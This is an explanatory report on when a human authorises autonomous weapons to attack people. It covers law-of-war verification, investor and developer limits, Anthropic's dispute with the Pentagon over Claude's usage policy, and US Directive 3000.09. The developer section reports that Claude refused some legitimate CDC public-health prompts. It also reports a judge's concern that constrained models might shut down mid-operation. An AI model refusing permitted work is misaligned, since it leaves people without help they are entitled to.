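# Human authorisation of lethal force by autonomous weapons, and the conditions for defensive autonomy

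## What counts as a human authorising a weapon to attack a person?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Such weapons predate modern artificial intelligence. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. Armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against missiles, aircraft, radars and warships, in places with few civilians. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) expects machine learning to extend their use to more kinds of targets and places. Those targets could include people. States have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade.

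One proposed limit is that no weapon should attack a person without human authorisation. This means that an identified person, with the authority to do so, must decide to permit an attack on a given target or a defined set of targets. How strict the limit is depends largely on how loosely that person may define the set. An officer who approves a strike on a soldier she is watching has authorised an attack, but so has an officer who launches a drone with instructions to hit any armed figure it finds in a valley that afternoon, even though he does not know who that will be.

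### From search to impact

An attack involves six tasks: detecting a possible target, identifying it, selecting it over other candidates, authorising an attack on it, engaging it with force, and assessing the result. For example, an army unit might suspect that enemy infantry are in a wood. A surveillance drone picks up heat sources among the trees (detection). An analyst, or image-recognition software, judges that they are people carrying rifles (identification). A planner chooses them over a mortar position two kilometres away (selection), and a commander approves the strike (authorisation). A second drone flies in and explodes (engagement), and the first drone films the aftermath (assessment).

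Armies usually go through this list more than once. Sari reads NATO's targeting doctrine as a series of tests that staff apply to narrow a large pool of candidate targets. For a planned strike, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, first approves the types of target that may enter the process. Intelligence staff locate and describe individual candidates. Others check how accurate and recent the intelligence is, and each candidate undergoes a validation review to determine whether it is a lawful target and whether striking it would fit the rules of engagement. Staff then rank the remaining candidates, and the joint force commander approves a final list, which serves as an order to the units below. Just before the strike, the crew that will fire must still obtain "positive identification", which means reasonable certainty that the person or object in front of them is the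 one on the list. With a fleeting target, a single team may apply the same tests in quick succession.

Even when a weapon "selects its own targets", humans have almost always done some of the selecting. They have usually chosen the category of target beforehand, built the target profile (the sensor pattern that the weapon treats as a target, such as a radar signature, a vehicle shape or a human figure), and set how close a match must be before the weapon fires.

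Machines already do some of the work at every stage. The US military's Project Maven applies image recognition to drone video and satellite pictures to detect, classify and track objects. Israel's Habsora system reportedly cross-checks telephone, imagery and location data, for instance to confirm that a flagged phone is at a particular address. Judging whether a source is credible has proved harder to automate, and Sari finds no system that runs the entire process. Writers on the subject most often cite the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a drone that reportedly attacked retreating forces in Libya in March 2020. A UN panel of experts credited it with a "fire, forget and find" capability, but Sari observes that the panel's account, even taken at face value, does not establish that the drone vetted and validated its targets on board. There is far less to vet when the target is an incoming missile, and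 the Phalanx goes from search to kill assessment with no operator input during the engagement.

Under the definition above, only a person can authorise an attack. When a weapon fires without an operator approving that particular attack, somebody authorised it earlier and in more general terms. Weapons differ in how much earlier this happens and how general the terms are.

### Types of weapon

Classifications of weapon autonomy usually depend on who chooses the particular target, not on how sophisticated the software is.

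A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets to humans but does not itself apply force. Maven and Habsora are examples. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, accepts that such software may pass its output to a weapon without making the weapon autonomous, as long as a human decides whether to attack. Whether that human examines the recommendation before approving it is a separate problem.

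A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that a human has already selected. For example, a missile might home in on one radar that the crew picked out. Its seeker improves the aim but does not choose between targets.

An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that can attack without human approval, but that a human watches and can stop. The US Department of Defense's definition of autonomous weapons expressly includes these weapons. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) treat this definition as the model of the standard view, and the definition in the report that the UN expert group adopted by consensus in September 2026 largely follows it. Human operators currently watch almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian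 Law* (2026).

Lundgren and Wood point out that the standard definition is broad enough to cover missile interceptors that have existed for decades, and even landmines. The ICRC agrees about mines and calls them rudimentary autonomous weapons, because a footstep sets one off without a human decision. Sari would exclude them because a mine typically just reacts, without applying criteria or comparing candidate targets. An autonomous weapon is anti-personnel if its target profile represents people or if people trigger it by presence, proximity or contact. If the ICRC is right, most states have already banned one such weapon, in the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines.

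The same hardware can also change from a semi-autonomous weapon to an autonomous one. Rafael's SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that learns what a type of target looks like before a strike, then compares its camera image with what it has learned. In standard use, the pilot chooses the target type and allocates a particular target to each bomb, which makes it semi-autonomous. If the bomb cannot find its target, the manufacturer says the user's own policy and rules of engagement determine whether it may attack a different one. A change in policy, perhaps with a software update, could therefore make it an autonomous weapon.

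### Three decisions under one name

The word "authorisation" covers three kinds of decision, which differ greatly in how much they leave undecided. In *target approval*, a person approves an attack on one identified target. In *group approval*, a person picks out a specific group and approves an attack on it. In *profile approval*, a person approves attacks on anything that matches a target profile within a set area and period.

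Semi-autonomous weapons use target or group approval, and autonomous weapons use profile approval. The chair of the UN expert group drew the same distinction in September 2026. On his account, a "specific group of targets" is one that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they have set only a category and the system determines which of its members to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous.

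A hypothetical small attack drone carries a thermal camera, software that recognises human figures and rifles, and a warhead large enough to kill one person.

Under target approval, the operator watches live video, sees a soldier setting up a machine gun, marks him on the screen and approves the attack. The software follows him and steers the drone. A human has chosen the person who dies, even if the radio link fails a moment later, provided the drone stays on the same man. But the soldier might run behind a wall and a different person might come out. Norway's military manual, as Sari reports, requires attackers to re-identify a person they have lost from sight. A drone that locks onto the nearest human shape has not done this, and nobody approved an attack on the person it is now following.

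In group approval, an operator might see eight soldiers crossing a field, conclude that all eight are lawful targets, and tell the drone to attack them. The drone hits whichever one it reaches first. The software selected him from the eight, but only after the operator had looked at him and decided that he could be killed, so it seems fair to say that a human chose him as a member of the group. The claim weakens as the group breaks up. Once the eight have reached a village and mixed with other people, the drone may be able to identify targets only by a profile, such as "figure with a rifle, near these coordinates".

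Under profile approval, the operator chooses a description, a place and a period of time. He need not have seen anyone, and no human chooses the person who is killed. For example, an operator draws a box two kilometres square on a map, sets a two-hour limit, loads the profile for a person carrying a rifle, and launches a drone. After ninety minutes the drone finds a match and dives. The match may be an enemy soldier, but it may equally be a soldier walking out to surrender with his rifle held over his head, or a farmer with a hunting gun.

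An operator who supervises a weapon and can call off its attack has not necessarily authorised that attack. If the operator watches the video and has a button that stops the dive, they could spare the victim, but the attack goes ahead in the same way if they are looking at another screen. The operator may never have noticed the victim, so it is hard to describe their failure to object as a decision about that person.

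### The rules that an attack must satisfy

To be lawful, an authorised attack must still meet the conditions of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Four of these conditions matter most here.

The principle of distinction requires fighting parties to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires that a person be presumed a civilian in case of doubt.

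Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage depend on where and when the strike takes place.

The rule of precaution requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, give warning where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive.

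Nobody may attack a fighter who is surrendering or who is defenceless because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. Lawyers call such people *hors de combat*, or "out of the fight". A related rule forbids denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

People are much harder than equipment to classify under these rules when a weapon works from a profile. A tank is a military objective by nature and will very probably still be one an hour after launch, but a soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who puts down his weapon and raises his hands, which may look similar in sensor data to a soldier about to shoulder a weapon and fire. There is also no agreed signal of surrender to programme in. Belgium and France take a white flag to mean surrender, while Canada and the United States take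 it as a wish to negotiate. Civilians are also hard to classify, because their protection can depend on motive. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to help the enemy loses protection, but one who steals them to sell does not.

The ICRC concludes from this that it is difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It adds that swarms of weapons unable to recognise surrender or injury might amount to a denial of quarter, since one could expect them to strike many fighters already out of action. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) repeats the warning about quarter and extends the concern to policing, where human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

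### Whether verification can end at launch

With target approval, the attacker can complete all checks on the target before launching the weapon. This isn't possible with profile approval, because no specific person has been identified yet, and lawyers disagree about the legal implications.

The ICRC holds that humans must complete the legal assessment before they activate an autonomous weapon. It argues that the rules on attacks presuppose human judgement about a particular context, and that humans cannot hand that judgement to a machine. An autonomous weapon by definition acts without human intervention once it is active, so activation is the last moment at which anyone can exercise that judgement. The attack therefore begins at activation, much as several of the treaty rules on mines apply from the moment a soldier lays one. The person who activates the weapon must be satisfied that every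 strike it could make will be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it, anywhere it operates and for as long as it is active. Nobody could honestly be satisfied of that without tight limits on the targets, the area, the duration and the presence of civilians. The ICRC wants a treaty to impose those limits and to prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people.

Sari breaks the duty to verify into four parts. The attacker must gather information about the target, assess how reliable that information is, classify the target in law, and confirm that what is about to be hit is the target so classified. He calls the last part individuation. An attacker may know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives and still not know whether the shape on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. The treaty duty is to verify "the objectives to be attacked", and courts have also read it as applying to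 the specific target. When the Yugoslavia tribunal examined the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, it asked whether credible intelligence supported the classification of the specific target, and found none. Israel's Supreme Court has required thoroughly verified information about the identity and activity of the particular civilian who the army says is taking part in hostilities.

If the duty attaches to a particular person or object, nobody can complete it while that person or object is still unknown. He therefore concludes that the duty continues after activation, and that in an autonomous weapon the machine performs part of it. He illustrates this with the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and searches for radar emissions. It compares them with a stored library of hostile radars, dives on a match, and aborts if the radar switches off. Humans decided beforehand that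 active enemy air-defence radars are military objectives, compiled the library, and set the confidence required for a match. The weapon gathers the signals, assesses the match, and determines which radar it will hit.

Sari argues, against the ICRC, that nobody can cleanly separate the technical tasks it would allow machines to do from the legal determinations it reserves for humans, because matching a signal to a profile at a prescribed level of confidence is already part of verification. He also argues that if humans must make every legal determination before launch, and individuation can happen only after launch, then no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC itself does not accept. His shorter Lieber Institute paper, *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), adds that the ICRC elsewhere insists on collecting and analysing information up to the launch of an attack and,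 as far as feasible, while it is under way. If the attack starts when an autonomous weapon is activated, only the machine can collect that information afterwards.

These are good arguments against the ICRC's account of timing, but they do less to undermine its practical advice. A user who sends a weapon into an area where only enemy radars could trigger it has in effect verified every possible target in advance, and the strict limits are meant to bring about that situation. The argument is also weakest when the targets are people, the case that matters most here. The Harpy recognises a radar by its emission, the feature that defines the category, so a match leaves little to judge. Sari himself notes that reliability becomes less certain when a weapon uses learned features that merely stand in for the legally relevant ones, as the SPICE-250 does. A weapon that targets people has only such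 stand-ins to use. A rifle or a uniform may suggest that someone is a combatant, but neither shows that the person has not surrendered.

On his reading, a machine may do all of the verification only if it can verify targets above the threshold of doubt and the military benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. If humans can feasibly verify targets with more confidence, the duty requires their involvement, other things being equal. The treaty gives no number for the threshold, and states disagree about it. Norway asks that a target be more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain want reasonable certainty, and the United Kingdom gives the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial.

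Proportionality raises the same problem of timing, since no one can weigh the harm around a target before knowing where the target is. Sari sees three ways to comply after launch. The weapon can pass its sensor data to a human who makes the assessment, which is slower. It can make the assessment itself, though it is widely agreed that current systems can't do this. Or its makers can programme it to break off whenever civilians or civilian objects are at risk, which would rule out many attacks. If the human who receives the data also has to confirm that the figure on the screen is a lawful target, then a human is selecting the individual, and the weapon is no longer autonomous for that attack. Breaking off when civilians are near would not protect a wounded soldier lying alone in a field. To spare him, the weapon would have to recognise that he is out of the fight, but both systems Sari examines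 are weapons against equipment.

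## Which investors and developers have set this limit, and can they make buyers keep it?

No treaty yet settles what kind of approval is enough when a weapon's target is a person. Some investors and technology companies have set their own limits by declining to fund certain weapons or to supply software for them. They write of "meaningful human control", rarely of "authorisation", or rule out "lethal autonomous" weapons without explaining what a human must do to keep a weapon out of that category. A drone that attacks anyone who matches a profile while an operator watches would break some of these limits and might satisfy others.

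### Investors

The most detailed investor text is *Support the Investor Statement on Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 non-governmental organisations, and Etica Funds, an Italian manager of ethical mutual funds. Investors who sign it urge governments to negotiate a treaty that would ensure human control over the use of force and prohibit machines that target people.

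The organisers want the treaty to cover every weapon that, once a person has activated it, can use force in response to sensor readings without further human approval. It would ban weapons that nobody can meaningfully control, such as one with no limit on where or how long it operates, or one that could switch to a new type of target mid-mission without human approval. It would also ban all weapons that target humans, "even when used with human control". Weapons that target equipment would remain legal as long as their users understood the weapon and its surroundings well enough to predict the effects.

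For weapons that target people, the ban goes further than requiring human authorisation. An officer who gives only profile approval but watches the video, ready to abort, has some control, but the weapon would still be illegal. The ban would not cover a drone used with target approval. Group approval is harder to classify because a human has approved every possible victim, but sensor processing still determines the specific target and the moment of attack, which meets the organisers' definition of an autonomous weapon.

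The organisers make no exception for defence. An interceptor that fires only at missiles would hardly need one, because the treaty would regulate it, not ban it. The ban on targeting people would remain even if the technology improved, because the organisers object to reducing people to data, however accurate the data is.

Investors who sign Stop Killer Robots' *Investor Statement on Autonomous Weapons* address governments and do not promise to sell any shares or question any company. The statement listed twenty signatories in October 2025, including Storebrand Asset Management, Banca Etica and a congregation of Catholic sisters. Triodos Bank has also signed. Etica Funds' *Stop Killer Robots* reports that 41 institutions had signed by the start of 2026, with combined assets of more than 247 billion (presumably euros). That averages about 6 billion each, while the largest asset managers each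 handle trillions. Many of the signatories were already ethical or religious investors, so they probably had few shares in arms makers to sell.

The regulation governing the European Defence Fund, through which the EU pays for joint military research and development, bars it from funding the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to select and engage targets in strikes against humans. The fund can still pay for early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures. Stop Killer Robots' *No killer robots for European Defence Fund* records that negotiators provisionally agreed on the limit in February 2019. The disarmament group Article 36 (2024) stresses that the limit is binding law, unlike the European Parliament's earlier resolutions on the subject.

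This comes close to banning unauthorised attacks on people, with an exception for defence, but the word "possibility" weakens it. A weapon qualifies for funding if a human could control those decisions, whether or not anyone does in a given attack. A drone with one mode in which the operator approves each target and another in which it selects and attacks targets on its own might well qualify. The rule also covers only the fund's own money, so a member state can still pay for an excluded weapon from its national budget.

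Other funds have more general policies. The NATO Innovation Fund invests in start-ups whose technology has civilian, defence and security uses, so a ban on military work would defeat its purpose. Its *NIF Responsible Investment Policy* (2025) instead uses the alliance's Principles of Responsible Use as a guide, and the fund appended those principles to its *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy 2026* (2026). The New Zealand venture firm Icehouse Ventures says in *Do you have an ESG policy?* that it will not invest in companies with "significant involvement" in military weapons of any kind. That excludes a company that makes attack drones, but not clearly a start-up whose image-recognition software the drone maker later buys.

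According to a report carried by BeBeez, investors' ethical red lines around defence technology have eroded since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and European investment in defence, security and resilience technology reached a record $5.2 billion in 2024. Amnesty International (2023) also found no evidence that 44 of the venture capital firms and start-up accelerators it surveyed (83%) did any human rights due diligence.

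### Developers

In 2018 technology leaders signed a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons (World Economic Forum, *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots*, 2018). Arvind Ganesan of Human Rights Watch describes its terms in *What investors should know about defence tech investing*, an essay for the venture capital firm Atomico. The signatories, who included investors, promised to press governments for limits and to take no part in developing, making, trading or using the weapons. The pledge was voluntary and concerned the signatories' own conduct.

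Google once banned the use of its AI to develop weapons or surveillance tools. This rule was broader than a requirement for human authorisation, because it would have excluded a missile that needs approval for every shot as well as one that needs none. Google relaxed the ban in 2025. Olson (2025), in *To Fight Drone Wars, EU Needs Tech-Style Finance*, describes the change as part of a wider turn towards defence among technology companies and investors. A company that has made a promise only to the public can withdraw it without the agreement of any customer or court when its commercial interests or its view of the world change.

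Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, set the limit that has been tested most severely. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024 under a usage policy, a set of conditions that customers accept. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account, in Judge Rita Lin's summary of the facts of the lawsuit that followed. The policy for military customers was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

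The word "lethal" suggests that the company had attacks on people in mind, though the phrase would also fit a strike on a crewed tank. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) describes the red line as ruling out weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement. The limit, as described there, would allow software that recommends targets to an officer, however quickly the officer approves them. It might even allow a weapon whose operator only watches, since watching is a form of involvement.

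Anthropic based its limit on weapons largely on the shortcomings of current technology. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and said publicly that some uses went beyond "what today's technology can safely and reliably do". A better model would remove that objection. But Amodei had also written in January 2026 of the need for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the company said that dropping its limits would contradict its deeply held values. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic would lift the limit for a model it considered reliable enough.

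The Pentagon instead wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Some arms manufacturers also let the customer decide on this limit, as Rafael does with the SPICE-250 bomb.

| Text | Which targets? | What must a human do? | Exception for defence? | Permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty sought by Stop Killer Robots and Etica Funds | Bans autonomous weapons that target people, regulates the rest | Human control does not make a weapon that targets people acceptable | None, but anti-missile weapons could stay legal | Yes |
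| European Defence Fund rule | People | Be able to control selection and engagement | Yes, for early warning and countermeasures | Until the EU amends the regulation |
| Anthropic's military usage policy | "Lethal" uses, so probably people | Take some part, with no stated minimum | No general one, though the Pentagon says Anthropic offered case-by-case exceptions | Partly tied to present reliability |
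| "All lawful uses" | No limit beyond the law | Whatever the law requires | Unnecessary | Changes with the law |

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic remove all its restrictions and accept the "all lawful uses" clause, which would also cover contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From December to early March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei wrote that Anthropic proposed the limits because of what it knew about how its models fail, not to second-guess the military's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon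 move to another supplier.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, instructed his department on 9 January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. By an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the language. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep out suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that the first threat implied that the company was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential to it.

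Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He made the formal determination on 3 March, under two statutes, and that week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days. The two sides were still negotiating on 4 March, when Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

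OpenAI had by then announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon, hours after the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a staff memo that The Information published. He was a competitor who had just lost the customer, so his opinion is weak evidence about the terms. Hegseth's January instruction is better evidence because it covered every AI contract, and Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon's other vendors would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. Unless he made an exception, OpenAI accepted the clause that Anthropic had refused. Any further protection would then have to come from the law, Pentagon policy or the model's behaviour, because the contract could not forbid a lawful use.

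Employees of two competitors, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The court rulings

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because challenges under one of the two statutes can be heard only by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The other case went to Judge Lin in San Francisco. She suspended the government's measures in late March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim.

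Lin found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had not given it a proper chance to respond first. The statute at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit that definition. The government's explanation had also shifted. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic submitted unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A week later, Michael cited only the risk that a future version might arrive already tampered with. The government eventually conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only reason for treating Claude differently was distrust of the company.

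The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, declined in April to suspend the exclusion while the case was pending. The judges weighed the financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. On 25 September they upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority considered it reasonable to designate Anthropic after the company refused the two uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

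The decision depended heavily on whether a supply-chain risk must involve bad intent. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that under the majority's reading of the second statute, motive does not matter. To "manipulate" a system means only to arrange, operate or control it skilfully, and to "deny" its operation means only to decline to allow something. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson held that Congress had been concerned with "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. She objected that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk simply because it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

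The two rulings concern different statutes, so both can stand, although they conflict on whether the government retaliated. The exclusion under the second statute remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive.

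### How investors and suppliers can enforce a limit

#### Exclusion from a portfolio

An investor can refuse to hold shares in companies that make a given weapon. 7IM, a British asset manager, invests partly through outside fund managers. Under its *Controversial weapons exclusion policy*, it asks each active manager to commit to its exclusions before investing with them. Managers it already used when it adopted the policy had twelve months to comply. A data provider checks the holdings, and if it finds a breach, 7IM asks the manager whether the information is correct and the holding justified.

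This works best for weapons that an analyst can recognise from a catalogue, such as cluster bombs. Autonomy often depends on settings, so an air force could change its policy on the SPICE-250 without any change to the manufacturer's list of products. Software with both civilian and military uses is even harder to classify. Investors also have less legal support because no treaty bans autonomous weapons, whereas Ganesan notes that many parties to the treaty banning cluster munitions regard investment in their production as prohibited assistance. And when an investor sells its shares, somebody else buys them, so the sale may have little effect on the company unless many investors sell at once.

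Investors can also support a company that keeps to a limit. The Nathan Cummings Foundation, Omidyar Network and several other investors joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Such support may matter more to a supplier under pressure than disapproval from funds that would not have bought its shares anyway.

#### Investment covenants

Investors who put money directly into a company can write conditions into the investment agreement. These might forbid the company from selling a product for use in attacks on people that no human has authorised, or require the board's consent to any military sale. If the company breaks a condition, the investor can sue for breach of contract.

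The first difficulty is bargaining power. In a venture funding round, one lead investor usually negotiates the terms and the others accept them. Icehouse Ventures' *Responsible Investment Policy* says the firm will encourage its preferred terms in every investment but may be unable to require them where it does not lead. Restrictions set by a venture fund's own backers can be more effective. Pension funds and other backers invest under partnership agreements, some of which still bar investment in weapons. Nicholas Nelson, a defence investor whom BeBeez quotes, says these legacy terms keep many investors out of lethal battlefield technology. But the terms apply to an existing fund, and backers can drop them from the next one.

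Even a strict covenant binds only the company that accepted it. An army that buys the company's drones has made no promise to the investor, and neither has another army that later buys them second-hand. The investor could punish the company for selling to the wrong customer, but it has no claim against a customer that switches off the human approval step.

#### Contract terms

A supplier can bind the customer directly, as Anthropic's usage policy did. But the policy bound the customer only by contract, and Anthropic had little way to tell whether the customer was following it. Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude or read the prompts. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see those either. People who know of a breach in classified work are generally not free to tell the supplier.

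A developer's restriction reaches the eventual user only if everyone in between passes it on. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's part in deployment ends when it provides the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Asking companies further down the chain how the model is used can also damage the developer's relations with the government. The government called Anthropic hostile partly because an executive had apparently asked about Claude's use in an operation while talking to a software vendor. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

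A supplier that discovered a breach could sue or end the contract, but only after the attack had happened. Ganesan advises investors to ask what contract clauses a company has and whether it can monitor or limit military use. He warns that once a product has been sold or contracted for classified purposes, the company "may have little to no control" over it.

#### Technical restrictions

A restriction built into the product does not depend on the customer's goodwill. A manufacturer could build a drone that will not dive until an operator approves, or a developer could train a model to refuse certain requests. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to arrange more suitable access. A model trained this way would still refuse such requests on a classified network where the developer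 cannot see how it is used.

That case also shows that the method can block legitimate requests, since a public health agency had good reasons to ask. The method is also likely to allow some prohibited uses. A model asked to rank the vehicles in a batch of images may have no information about whether an officer will review the list or a weapon will act on it. A customer who buys hardware and controls its software may be able to remove the approval step.

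The more serious obstacle is that buyers test for such restrictions and may treat them as defects. The Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for operations. Katsas's fear that a constrained model will fail in the middle of an operation applies to exactly this kind of safeguard. The Pentagon can easily ignore a limit in secret if it exists only on paper. But a limit that works without the Pentagon's cooperation can, on the majority's reading of the statute, be grounds for excluding the supplier.

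#### Withdrawal

A supplier's last resort is to stop supplying. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon change vendors, but it could not have shut down the copies of Claude already in use. It also did not control the timing, because Hegseth directed the company to go on serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out.

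The buyer can then turn to another supplier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was close to completing the move. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. By refusing, Anthropic kept new versions of its model out of uses it opposed, but it could not make the next supplier impose the same limit. The refusal would have had more effect if the other leading developers had refused too.

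### Should suppliers have a say in how force is used?

The usual objection is that investors and developers should not impose this limit on buyers. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that officials who answer to the president and the public must decide how war is conducted, and that a vendor that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology creates an operational risk even if it means no harm. Voters can remove a government but have no vote on a company's board. A commander with tools from five suppliers might also have to follow five sets of rules, none approved by a legislature.

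This argument is persuasive against a supplier that wants to decide case by case. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies. But if Michael's account is right, the offer was poor, because a company executive on the telephone has no place in the chain of command and would not be accountable for the attack.

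The objection is much weaker against a supplier that states its conditions in advance and declines the contract if the buyer rejects them. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Hegseth could still buy from someone else, and said he had many other vendors. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. But the right to choose a supplier does not include a right to punish one for refusing, and Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* points out, in a summary of the May hearing, that the government did not simply wind down the relationship.

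The reply is weaker if only one or two companies can provide a capability that the armed forces need, because their refusal would then come close to setting policy for the country. The Pentagon replaced Claude quickly, so that was not the situation here, but it could arise with a more specialised product.

Lawyers disagree about whether the law requires a human to verify each target before an autonomous weapon attacks, so if the contract permits "all lawful uses", the buyer's own lawyers would choose the interpretation. Policy provides no firmer limit. Human Rights Watch reads Hegseth's January memorandum as apparently removing a requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate judgement. If elected representatives should decide how force is used, that is a reason for a legislature to settle in public when a human must authorise an attack. Such a law would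 bind the Pentagon and all its suppliers.

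## What do governments require of autonomous weapons?

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which governs how the department designs, buys, tests and uses them. The department first issued it in 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, and it does not require manual control of them, although news reports have sometimes described it as a ban.

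### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The central requirement of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right amount of judgment can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare, the circumstances and even the particular function inside a weapon. The Congressional Research Service adds that people can exercise judgment through broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes an example from Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the same service, in which a human assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

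That is profile approval, so an officer could meet the standard without seeing any of the people the weapon might kill. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must still act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more instructions.

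The directive accepts some risk of hitting the wrong target. It requires the department to minimise failures, but defines minimising them as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. It states explicitly that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. An absolute limit, by contrast, prohibits an unapproved attack on a person even when the attack would probably succeed and hit a lawful target.

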